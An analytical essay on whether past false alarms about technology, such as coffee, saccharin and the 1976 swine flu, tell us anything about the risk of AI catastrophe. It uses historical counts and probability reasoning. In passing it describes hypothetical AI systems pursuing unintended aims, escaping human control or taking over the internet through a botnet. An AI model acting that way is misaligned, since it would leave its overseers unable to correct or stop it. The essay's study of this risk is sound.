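# Do Past False Alarms About Technology Tell Us Anything About AI Catastrophe?

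## The argument from past false alarms

The argument from past false alarms is a common reply to warnings that a new technology is dangerous. People once feared coffee, trains, television and overpopulation, the argument goes, and those fears came to nothing, so the latest one probably will too. In recent years the latest fear has been that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe with no recovery. Some of those who make the argument build AI themselves and have a stake in its use. Although the argument is often made as a joke, builders of technology have often been right to dismiss warnings, so how far that record applies to AI is a serious question.

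The warning about AI is that companies may build systems more capable than people at nearly every kind of mental work, and that those systems may pursue aims nobody intended. If people then cannot stop or correct them, humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future. For years this idea circulated mostly among AI researchers and on a few online forums. By September 2026, Fortune (2026) was reporting that it had entered mainstream politics, citing Senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz as signs of the change.

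### Coffee, the printing press and Rutherford

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called fears about AI a "moral panic" and compared them to old fears about video games and the bicycle (Hogg 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, made a similar comparison in Toronto in June 2023, when he spoke against the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*). He reminded the audience that Socrates opposed writing and that people once doubted whether a passenger could breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour.

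He was still making the case three years later at the VivaTech fair in Paris. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist the printing press, which went on to bring mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. He considers large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the same kind of technology.

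Daniel Jeffries, a technology writer, made the argument using the history of coffee. The newsletter *AI #45* reprinted much of his thread, which had drawn more than 800,000 views. Jeffries wrote that kings and queens saw coffeehouses as breeding grounds for revolution, shut them down and arrested their owners, while some rulers in the Islamic world attacked coffee as an intoxicant. He said nobody remembers that fight today. He predicted that the fight over AI would be forgotten too, and that within a decade children would grow up with AI and wonder what the fuss had been about.

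Matthew Yglesias, a journalist, replied that one could write the same thread to mock people who worried about crack in the 1980s or about the mass marketing of oxycodone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic commentators on AI risk, imagined a parent asking an engineer whether a new bridge was safe for the children. He said a good engineer would show the calculations, while a very bad one would compare being scared of the bridge to being scared of coffee.

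Davidad, an AI researcher, disputed the history instead. Charles II tried to ban coffeehouses in 1675 because they helped his enemies exchange information, and in 1688 English lords invited the Dutch to invade. The king foresaw a real threat, and so did the authorities in LeCun's story, since a printing press that helped end feudalism did roughly what a feudal ruler would have feared. Later generations like how things turned out, but that doesn't make the alarms false, so these examples are hard to count as failed predictions.

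People who worry about AI also argue from single cases. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the nuclear chain reaction less than twenty-four hours before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. The story is meant to show that experts who call superhuman AI impossible may be wrong too, but it proves only that somebody once called a possible thing impossible. People have also called perpetual motion impossible, and they were right. Some on the worried side have conceded that the Rutherford story has the same defect as the coffee thread. Either story can challenge someone who claims complete certainty, but few people do. To show more than that, people who cite the coffee thread would have to show that baseless panics outnumber ignored dangers, and people who cite Rutherford would have to show that mistaken claims of impossibility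 outnumber correct ones.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People have issued many warnings, that is, public claims that a technology or trend would do serious harm.
2. Most of those warnings failed, and the builders who dismissed them were right.
3. The claim that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe is another warning of the same kind.
4. Therefore the claim about AI is probably false.

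Premise 2 is a claim about history, which people can check. Premise 3 is harder to check because it assumes that success at judging one kind of case gives us reason to expect success at judging another. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), a catalogue of objections to AI risk, rejects this inference outright, calling it a "false future equivalence" to assume that new forms of intelligence will grow as earlier examples did. That rejection is a little hasty. Every forecast, including a pessimistic one, assumes that the future resembles the past in some respects, so the dispute has to be about which similarities matter.

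Premise 2 also packs together claims that people rarely separate:

- (a) Most warnings about technology are false.
- (b) Builders judge warnings better than outsiders do.
- (c) Societies recover from the harms that do occur.

To test whether most warnings are false, a historian would collect warnings without looking at how each one turned out, then count the false ones. Jeffries instead began with a drink already known to be harmless enough. A fair sample would have to include the warnings about tobacco and leaded petrol. If the great majority of warnings in such a sample proved false, that would lower people's initial confidence in the AI warning, but also in every other new warning, because the count contains no evidence specific to AI.

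Testing whether builders judge a technology better than outsiders requires comparing what both groups said about the same technology at the same time, then scoring both against what happened. Failed warnings alone cannot settle the question, because many of the people who raised false alarms were kings and clerics, whose judgement any builder could easily have beaten. Some comparisons also go against the builders. Davidad recounts that in the 1850s Isambard Kingdom Brunel, perhaps the greatest engineer who ever lived, vehemently opposed mandatory safety standards for bridges. Britain introduced standards anyway, and bridge design kept advancing.

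LeCun relies on the builders' judgement when he says of AI, in an interview that Digital Trends reported, "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it." That depends on the builders realising it in time, and they disagree about the danger. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) compares the alarm about AI with the sociologist Stanley Cohen's model of a moral panic, in which public figures condemn somebody else's behaviour. It finds the reverse in AI, where the chief promoters of the catastrophic story are the AI companies' own chief executives, scientists and investors. The paper attributes this to marketing, since a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. Whatever the motive, anyone who trusts the builders still has to choose which ones to trust. *On AI Doom*, an essay of 2026, cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance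 of a "really, really bad outcome" at 25 percent, while LeCun calls the idea of AI escaping human control ridiculous.

Unlike the other two claims, the claim about recovery does not require the warnings to have been false. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, says that about a quarter of the bridges built in the late 1800s collapsed. People were right to be nervous about bridges, but they kept building them and made them better. LeCun makes the same kind of case from aviation. Before the Toronto debate, he told The Hub that making AI safe is "just another engineering problem", and that demanding proof of safety now is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. Aviation is evidence of recovery only because early aircraft were dangerous, so it also counts against the idea that such fears are usually baseless. The history of coffee can't be evidence of recovery, because coffee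 did no great harm.

### Harms that leave a second chance

Whether a society can recover depends on the kind of harm. A *bounded harm* is limited damage that people can observe and that leaves a society able to repair it and change course. For example, a bridge collapse kills people, but engineers can examine the wreck and make the next bridge stronger. A *one-shot catastrophe* is a global disaster after which there is no second attempt. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, some scientists worried that the heat of an explosion might start a fusion reaction in the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it would not, but if they had been wrong, nobody would have survived to correct the mistake. Human extinction caused by AI would be a one-shot catastrophe, as would a permanent loss of control over AI systems.

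Citing past recoveries as evidence against AI catastrophe is somewhat circular, because a list of harms from which societies recovered can contain only recoverable harms. The list is good evidence that societies would recover from another bridge failure, and perhaps from mass job losses. Amodei says that AI will wipe out half of entry-level white-collar work, though Fortune (2026) noted in May that mass job losses had yet to arrive. If they did, the damage would show up in statistics and governments would still exist to respond. The list is not evidence about extinction unless there is a separate reason to think that AI will fail in small ways first.

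LeCun does offer such a reason. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he paraphrases Yudkowsky as saying that if the builders get a superintelligent system slightly wrong and switch it on, it will immediately take over the world. He answers that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on board without testing it, and that airliners became safe over decades of fine-tuning. He is claiming that AI development will also be gradual, and that tests will reveal the danger while it is still small. That may be true, but the history of aviation cannot establish it, because the question is whether AI will resemble aviation in that respect.

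### How much a false alarm should count

Three terms from probability help explain how much evidence past false alarms provide, and a kitchen smoke alarm can illustrate them. Suppose a fire breaks out on one evening in a thousand. The alarm sounds on 90 percent of evenings with a fire. It also sounds on 9 percent of evenings without one, because of burnt toast.

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, and here the base rate of fire is one in a thousand. The *reference class* is the group from which the rate comes. If the cook in this kitchen tends to leave hot oil unattended, kitchens with careless cooks may be a better reference class, and the rate there might be one in a hundred. People can agree on the facts about every fire and still disagree about which class to use, and the same problem arises in choosing what to compare AI with. A *likelihood ratio*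 is how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For the alarm, it is 90 divided by 9, or 10.

The odds of a fire are 1 to 999 before the alarm sounds. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 10 gives odds of 10 to 999 afterwards, a chance of about 1 percent. So most alarms are false, but a fire is still about ten times as likely after an alarm as before it.

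If the toaster goes wrong and the alarm sounds on 45 percent of the evenings without a fire, the ratio drops to 2. The alarm then raises the chance of a fire only to about 0.2 percent, so the family is right to take less notice. More false alarms make the alarm less informative without making fires rarer. However bad the toaster gets, the ratio falls only to about 1, where the alarm carries no information and the chance of a fire is back at the base rate. The ratio could fall well below 1 only if the alarm sounded less often when there was a fire than when there was not.

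The coffee thread is weak evidence for the same reason. Everyone already knew that at least one past warning was silly. Someone who looks for a false alarm will find one whether real dangers are common or rare, so the likelihood ratio of a hand-picked example is close to 1.

A much better version of the argument uses the share of past warnings that came true, taken from a fair log, as the starting probability for a new warning, before looking at the reasons behind it. The obvious objection is that the AI warning comes with serious arguments. *On AI Doom*, which ends up taking the danger seriously, fairly states the reply that if every generation had predicted armageddon and had a well-reasoned case for it, it would be rational to discount the present generation's case even though it sounds reasonable. The essay quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who said that earlier generations had voiced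 fears of national decline "with just as much apparent reason." If false warnings usually sound convincing, a convincing case is weak evidence that a warning is true. But earlier fears of the end of the world may not have been so well argued, and the essay's search turns up only one close match, nuclear weapons.

Even this version only shifts a starting point. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader starts by giving the AI warning a 20 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Reading a fair log of failed warnings halves the odds to 1 to 8, or about 11 percent. The reader then looks at the AI systems themselves and finds something four times as probable if the warning is true as if it is false. The odds are now 1 to 2, or 33 percent. Without the log they would have been even, so the log mattered, but the facts about the technology outweighed it. Reassuring facts would instead have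 lowered the probability to well below 11 percent, and the log would have contributed to that result.

A warning that is probably false is not necessarily safe to ignore. Jeffries and Clegg seem to want that conclusion, but it requires a further premise about how much harm a mistake would do. A king who wrongly ignored the coffeehouses risked his throne, but England could carry on without him. A 1 percent chance of a fire is usually enough to make someone check the kitchen, and the people who take the AI warning seriously are mostly asking for something similar.

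## What happened to past warnings about technology

A few researchers have tried to count how many warnings about technology proved false, which requires a fair sample. Edward Lawless's *Technology and Social Shock* (1977) comes reasonably close to providing one. It collects episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public. His team started with more than 200 episodes and picked 45 for detailed study. They wanted a representative set but followed no firm rules in picking it, and they left out workplace hazards, ordinary transport accidents and nearly everything that involved government security. Still, episodes got onto the list because they had made news. Lawless could hardly have chosen them by how they turned out, since scientists changed their minds about many of these alarms after 1977.

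### Thirty-one alarms, a generation later

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur went back to 31 of Lawless's cases, all health warnings that became public issues between 1948 and 1971. They include thalidomide, DDT, asbestos, X-rays, mercury pollution, birth control pills, the flavouring MSG and the artificial sweeteners called cyclamates, according to *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), Resources for the Future's notice for a talk he gave that year.

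Mazur deliberately chose old cases because scientists who disagree about a hazard at first tend to agree eventually. He scored each warning by what scientists had come to believe about thirty years after Lawless wrote. He knew some critics would object that any verdict is political, since opponents of a technology predictably rate its risks higher than its supporters do, and experts take sides too. This objection is weaker for some cases than for others. For example, few people now dispute that thalidomide caused birth defects.

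Mazur judged that 18 of the 31 warnings pointed to real health threats and 13 did not, so most of the warnings were true in the sample closest to a random one. The majority is small, and reclassifying three of the 18 would reverse it. The sample also includes only warnings that reached the national news, and a list of every complaint about new technology would surely include more false alarms. But warnings that reached the news are the right comparison for AI, because warnings about AI have reached it too.

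Mazur mainly wanted to know whether a reader in, say, 1960 could have told the true warnings from the false alarms. According to J. W. Anderson's review of the book for *Resources*, also called *True Warnings and False Alarms*, two early signs helped. Alarms more often proved true when the news came from ordinary scientific research at a recognised institution than when it came from a government agent or a citizens' group. They also proved true more often when the papers were not already full of other health threats. Warnings that journalists or campaigners pushed hard were no more or less likely to be valid than those that got routine treatment.

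Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), the most influential warning in the set, turned the public against DDT. It had neither of Mazur's signs of a true warning, so anyone applying them at the time would have thought it less likely to be right. Carson was a writer with some scientific training, not a research scientist, and her book came soon after two other alarms, one about weedkiller on cranberries, which Mazur considers false, and one about thalidomide.

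Others doubt that early signs are much use. Bayesian Investor (2018), a blogger who picks stocks for a living, reviewed *Warnings*, a book by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy about experts whose warnings were ignored. One of them foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. The blogger replied that thousands of equally competent people constantly warn that something is wrong with some company, and that he ignores most of them because the correct warnings look so much like the mistaken ones. Finance may be a harder case than health, because people also issue warnings about companies to move the share price.

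The warning about AI would get a mixed score on Mazur's signs. Some of the people giving it are scientists at recognised institutions, but it developed as an argument about systems that did not exist yet, partly on online forums, and it now competes for attention with alarms about jobs. Carson was in roughly the same position. The comparison shows little either way, because Mazur drew his signs from 31 warnings about health, and laboratories could eventually test most of them.

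### Eighty-eight complaints about needless rules

A second count grew out of a volume of case studies that the European Environment Agency published in 2001 about early warnings that governments had ignored. Its editors also invited industry representatives to send in examples of the reverse mistake, precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For the follow-up volume, Hansen and Tickner searched for examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013).

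The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should act against a serious possible harm without waiting for full proof. Its critics say it produces *false positives*, or rules against dangers that do not exist. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. They counted a case as a real false positive only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later research showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk was not there. To judge the evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for national ones, and read the research papers if they found neither.

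| Verdict on the 88 cases | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists have not settled it | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

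The four confirmed cases are saccharin, food irradiation, Southern corn leaf blight and the swine flu of 1976. Scientists found that saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 the United States required a warning label. Researchers later concluded that the mechanism in rats does not apply to people. Irradiating food kills bacteria, but after studies reported fewer surviving offspring in animals fed irradiated food, American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and approved no new uses until the 1980s. The World Health Organization reviewed the evidence in 1981 and found such food safe. Corn leaf blight, a crop disease, only partly belongs on the list. The Department of Agriculture expected it to return in 1971 and had farmers plant extra corn. It did return, but it did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

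In 1976 the United States began an expensive vaccination programme against a swine flu epidemic that never came. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 virus, and one died. Officials had good reason to expect an epidemic. Big outbreaks had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which suggested an eleven-year cycle, and as far as anyone knew, every new strain had caused an epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government suspended the programme, because a rare nerve disease was appearing more often among the vaccinated. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the disease and six deaths.

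The officials in that story also argued from the historical record. Their base rate was 100 percent, but it came from a handful of epidemics. Hansen and Tickner think the decision may still have been reasonable, given how many people another pandemic like the one in 1918 would have killed. A count of true and false warnings leaves out how much harm each warning was meant to prevent.

Critics were right to call a warning a false alarm in four of the 88 cases. We can infer very little from this about how often warnings in general are false, because the list included only warnings that critics had already disputed.

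The definition also excludes many false alarms from the count. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of twelve children that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link and ten of its authors withdrew their support, but in the meantime the warning did harm because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner classify it as an unregulated alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That makes sense for their question, which is whether precaution leads to bad rules, but it leaves out some of the best evidence for the sceptics' view that warnings are usually false.

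If all 32 unsettled cases and all eleven unregulated alarms turned out to be groundless, false alarms would make up 47 of the 88. The share of false alarms on this list could therefore be anywhere from about one in twenty to slightly over half. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with ignored dangers. They had no count of ignored dangers to compare with their four false positives, only case studies that the Agency had selected because somebody ignored a danger.

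### The sceptics' reading of the same cases

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case that the alarms were mostly wrong. In *But Is It True?* (1995), he examined some of the most famous environmental scares in America. Hansen and Tickner cite the book for seven of the 88 cases on their list: acid rain, DDT, global warming, Love Canal and Times Beach (two towns contaminated by chemical waste), the cranberry scare, and Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. They classify none of the seven as a false positive. They count the cranberry scare as unsettled, Alar as a trade-off, and the other five as real risks.

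Acid rain shows how the two sides could draw different conclusions from the same facts. Wildavsky thought that it posed little or no threat to American forests, crops or lakes. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid rain had harmed certain sensitive ones, chiefly high-altitude spruce and fir. Hansen and Tickner count the risk as real because of that harm, while Wildavsky could cite the forests with no known damage. People who remember the headlines of the 1980s might reasonably say that the threat was real but exaggerated.

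That distinction matters more for AI than for acid rain. If AI systems do serious but limited damage, a scorer following Hansen and Tickner's rules would count the AI warning as a real risk, even though the specific claim about extinction would have been wrong. Some of Mazur's 18 valid warnings may also have overstated a real hazard, so his 58 percent is better read as the share of warnings that were at least partly right.

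Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the study of the 88 cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and Louis Anthony Cox (2007) criticized it in *Regulatory False Positives*. He called the question an excellent one to test empirically, but thought the criteria were questionable and counted many highly uncertain risks as "real". Hansen and Tickner's chapter gives some support to a related complaint, that a false alarm can remain classed as unsettled indefinitely if experts almost never certify that something is harmless. They mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies substances by whether they cause cancer, had listed only one as "probably not carcinogenic". They concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and printed the whole list so that others could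 try.

Lists of past false alarms differ on which warnings were false. *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, by Adam Lieberman and Simona Kwon of the American Council on Science and Health, runs from the cranberry scare of 1959 to later scares such as the one over mobile phones, and treats the Alar scare of 1989 as the peak. It supplied nearly a third of the 88 cases on Hansen and Tickner's list. They confirmed two of its scares, saccharin and food irradiation, as false alarms and judged six to be real risks. Of the seven alleged false alarms for which they cite Mazur, they judged two, MSG and mercury in fish, to be real. The 2023 review *Health Scares* gives hormone replacement therapy as an example, while Hansen and Tickner class its link to breast cancer as a real risk. These disagreements make any estimate of the share of true warnings too uncertain to quote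 to the nearest percent.

All of these lists are about health and the environment. Thierer's *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) makes the sceptics' case for information technology, using the alarm over violent media to show how to examine an appeal to fear. Information technology is closer to AI than pesticides are. But an account of how panics work cannot supply the missing number either, because it starts with warnings already judged to be panics.

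The sceptics are right that false alarms do harm. Mazur, who was trying to help people recognise true warnings, points out that a government that acts on a false alarm wastes money, frightens people for nothing and loses some of the credibility it will need next time. The 1976 vaccination programme had all these effects and also led to more than 4,100 lawsuits.

### Why the false alarms are easier to remember

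Many people have the impression that warnings about technology always fail, though the best counts suggest that somewhere near half were true. Part of the explanation is that failed warnings make better stories. Techdirt's *New Book Highlights How Technology Isn't Killing Society* (2010) repeats a typical list of feared technologies, including the printing press, which was expected to destroy the clergy, comic books, the bicycle and the washing machine. It draws the moral that "the techno-apocalypse never comes". The list also includes the car and the aeroplane, which have killed a great many people. The article's reason for calm is that cultures absorb new technology and come to see it as normal. This is true, but a society can get used to a harm in the same way, and the old warning about it then sounds quaint.

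Warnings that turn out to be true tend to become routine safety labels. *Manufacturing Uncertainty* (Michaels and Monforton, 2005) gives the example of aspirin, which raises the risk of Reye's syndrome in children who have a viral illness. Doctors in the United States reported 555 cases of the syndrome in 1980, before the government required a warning. Every bottle of aspirin sold there now has the label, which probably gets little public attention.

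Between 1917 and 1924, about 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch dials with radium, shaping their brushes with their tongues. *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (Mazur 1996) reports that eighteen of them had died by 1931. The doctor Harrison Martland warned that ten millionths of a gram of radium in the bones could kill, and the dial painters' working practices changed. But hardly anyone applied the lesson to other uses of radiation. Shoe shops kept using X-ray machines to check the fit of children's shoes. In 1944 doctors used X-rays to shrink Mazur's infected tonsils. Thousands of children received this treatment, and it caused thyroid cancer in some of them decades later. The shoe-shop machines are now gone, and most people have forgotten that they were once thought harmless.

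In 1945 the US Public Health Service began adding fluoride to the water of two cities for a ten-year trial, but enthusiastic dentists pressed for a national programme, and by 1951 the main medical and dental associations had endorsed one. Conservative groups protested that fluoride was a rat poison and that adding it to the water was a step towards socialism. Most people who know of the protesters today know them through the mad General Ripper in *Dr. Strangelove*. Mazur accepts that by the 1990s scientists could make a satisfying case that fluoridation was safe. He still thinks it was reckless to promote it nationwide in 1951 based on crude comparisons between towns, and he doubts that regulators would approve it today on the same evidence. The opponents included respectable scientists and physicians, but proponents had portrayed all opponents as extremists, and few neutral observers took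 their arguments seriously.

Knowing how an episode ended also changes how people judge what came before. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reports experiments, first published in 1975, in which Fischhoff told some readers how a historical episode had ended. Those readers rated that ending as more probable than other readers did, and they saw different details of the story as relevant. Hindsight therefore makes failed warnings look silly and real dangers look obvious, so people think it was easier to tell them apart than it was.

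Warnings that people heeded can be the hardest to judge. Sherman and Feller, in *The Foresight Dialectic*, note that a forecast can cause the outcome it describes or cause people to avoid it. Bauer, who studied public resistance to new technology, makes the related point that the public's reaction changes the technology, which then meets a different reaction. In the 1970s, for example, scientists found that nitrites, which protect bacon and ham against botulism, can react to form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 the government, without banning nitrites, required producers to use less of them and to add a form of vitamin C, or a similar compound, that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of inspections, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the carcinogens. Lieberman and Kwon later called the affair one of the greatest unfounded scares of recent times, a judgment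 that might well have seemed right to anyone who saw only the bacon of 1998, made after these changes.

Anyone whose warning did not come true can use this argument, by saying that disaster would have come if nobody had listened. Sometimes we can check by looking at places that took no precautions. The swine flu of 1976 did not reappear anywhere that winter, even in countries that had vaccinated nobody, so vaccination does not explain why the pandemic never came. For nitrites there is evidence of a different kind, because chemists could measure the carcinogens before and after the change. People who can offer neither kind of evidence should not get credit for preventing a disaster.

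Some of the mocked warnings were correct. The blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right* (2025), invents a character who recites the usual list of silly fears and then argues that all of them came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, coffeehouses did breed revolution, and books did weaken the habit of memorising long poems. algon33 adds that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, which is much harder to establish than the loss of textile jobs. algon33 also argues that warnings about divorce and sexual freedom came true from the point of view of the people who gave them.

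Several of these cases resemble Davidad's coffeehouses, where people count an alarm as false because they like the change it warned about. Nobody could reclassify the warning about extinction this way if it came true, because no later generation would exist to come to approve of it.

### What the counts leave out

Mazur studied warnings that made the news. A review in the library journal *Choice*, which his publisher quotes, noted that nobody had done a comparable study of warnings that got no attention and later proved true. Including those would raise the share of true warnings, but including obscure warnings that were wrong would lower it. Those are even harder to find, so the net effect is unknown.

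The counts also leave out warnings about the end of the world. The largest hazards on Hansen and Tickner's list are global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer, both of which they class as real, and Mazur's cases include fallout from nuclear tests. Most of the rest concern things like sweeteners, pesticides and medicines. Warnings of global destruction have a separate history, and a true one might leave nobody to record it. Neither Mazur's 58 percent nor the four in 88 can serve as a starting probability for human extinction.

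The other gap is in how well manufacturers judged their own products at the time. Neither study set out to score this. Mazur wanted to know which alarms were true, and Hansen and Tickner wanted to know which rules were needless. David Michaels's *Doubt is their Product* comes nearer to a record of builders' dismissals. It describes corporate campaigns against studies of beryllium, lead, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene and many other toxic substances. Michaels allows that the companies may have had legitimate arguments in some cases. But he chose his examples to expose a tactic, so they are no better as a sample of builders' judgement than the coffee thread is as a sample of warnings.

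A fair record must include the times when the builders were right. A researcher could start one by comparing what the manufacturers in Lawless's 45 episodes told newspapers at the time with what scientists believe now. The saccharin producers would probably turn out to have been right and the asbestos companies wrong. The comparison would show how often builders' dismissals were correct, but how much weight a single denial deserves also depends on how often the same builders deny real dangers.

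## How much a builder's denial tells you

A company that denies every warning about its products will be right whenever a warning is false. Even a long record of correct denials would not be evidence of good judgement, because the company would have denied the warnings even if they had been true. A denial is evidence that a warning is false only if the builder is more likely to deny false warnings than true ones. The likelihood ratio of a denial is the share of true warnings the builder denies, divided by the share of false warnings it denies.

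Nobody has measured how often manufacturers deny true and false warnings, so the rates used here are invented. Mazur's list of old health alarms has 18 true warnings and 13 false ones, so a warning from it has a 58 percent chance of being true. Suppose a manufacturer denies 95 percent of true warnings and 99 percent of false ones. It would deny about 17.1 of the 18 and 12.9 of the 13, so about 57 percent of the warnings it denied would be true, one percentage point lower than before the denial. A more selective manufacturer might deny 30 percent of true warnings and 95 percent of false ones, or 5.4 of the 18 and 12.35 of the 13. Its denial would lower the chance that a warning is true to about 30 percent.

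| Invented manufacturer | Denies true warnings | Denies false warnings | Chance the warning is true after a denial | Chance it is true without a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual denier | 95% | 99% | 57% | 87% |
| Selective denier | 30% | 95% | 30% | 95% |

Anyone who looked only at false alarms would rate the habitual denier as the better judge, since it correctly dismissed 99 percent of them. We can tell which kind of builder we are dealing with only from how it responds to true warnings, and lists like the coffee thread don't include any.

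The same ratios apply to any starting probability. A reader who gives the AI warning a 20 percent chance of being right would drop to about 19 percent after a denial from the manufacturer that denies habitually, and to about 7 percent after one from the selective manufacturer. So if AI builders resembled the selective manufacturer, their denials would be a good reason to worry less.

### A cigarette advertisement and an Audi

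In January 1954 American cigarette makers ran a joint advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and that they believed their products did not injure health. Eleven months earlier Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had surveyed the published research for the company and written that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. Reynolds signed the advertisement anyway, and the public learned of the survey only decades later, through lawsuits.

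This is a case of dishonesty, but it also complicates the claim that builders are the best judges, because what they know helps the rest of us only if they share it. In 1953 a member of Reynolds's own staff judged the warning well, ahead of many outsiders, but the company kept his judgement out of its public statements.

Audi had the same kind of motive, but its denial was mostly right. In November 1986 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that Audi 5000 saloons were accelerating on their own. Audi replied that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Engineers could test part of that reply by pressing the brake and accelerator of a stationary car together and seeing whether the brakes held. In 1989 the American road safety regulator reported that the brakes could have stopped the cars. It attributed the accidents mainly to drivers pressing the wrong pedal, though a fault in the idle control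 may have startled some of them first.

Audi would probably have blamed the drivers whatever the cause, so its word alone was weak evidence. But the brake test was strong evidence, and would have been just as strong if a rival had suggested it.

The builders who dismiss the AI warning haven't offered anything like the brake test. LeCun's comparison with jet airliners amounts to a prediction that future testing will go well. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told a conference in September 2026 that people can control AI systems because people build them, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Huang may be right that people can control AI, but the fact that they build it isn't enough to show this, since people also built the reactor at Chernobyl and lost control of it.

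### When an expert's judgement deserves trust

Without a decisive test, people usually trust the expert. Daniel Kahneman studied how badly intuitive judgement can fail, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who often succeeded by thinking of a single plan and checking it in their heads. The two psychologists set out to map their disagreements and found that they agreed on most of the important questions. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable clues and the expert has had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

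Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. People who pick individual stocks don't meet them, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasters don't meet them either. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus among researchers that expertise of this kind exists but develops only under specifiable conditions.

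AI builders probably meet both conditions in much of their daily work. An engineer who expects a change to improve a model can train it, test it and find out, many times over. Neither condition holds for a catastrophe. There are no past cases of people losing control of a superhuman system, so nobody can have learned the early signs. And a builder who wrongly rules out the danger would learn of the mistake only when it was too late to act on it.

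Kahneman and Klein call it *fractionated expertise* when people are expert in some parts of their work but not in others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain better than hail, and a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will prosper but not whether its shares are underpriced. Both experts and observers find it hard to see where the skill stops. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, because it often comes from having a coherent story rather than good evidence. LeCun's work on neural networks gives him a real advantage in judging what today's systems can do, but it doesn't follow that he can foresee whether people will keep control of systems that nobody has built.

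The same applies to builders who give the warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. This is a short-range forecast, but it would be hard to score, since agents could have the capability without anyone seeing them use it. His 25 percent chance of a really bad outcome is the kind of long-range judgement on which Tetlock's experts did no better than newspaper readers. If neither the builders who warn nor those who deny the danger have a tested forecasting skill, outsiders have less reason to defer to builders, but that doesn't make outsiders better judges.

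This criticism has two limits. First, Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but builders can also reason their way to a conclusion, as the Manhattan Project physicists did about the atmosphere. When they do, the public should judge the reasoning, and the builder's reputation matters much less. Second, parts of the AI problem do give feedback. Builders can test whether a model follows instructions or whether a safeguard holds, and they usually see the results before anyone else. This helps them judge current systems better than outsiders can, although it's unclear how much lessons from small failures would help with a final one.

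### The builders who give the warning

Many AI builders warn of catastrophe rather than deny the risk. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

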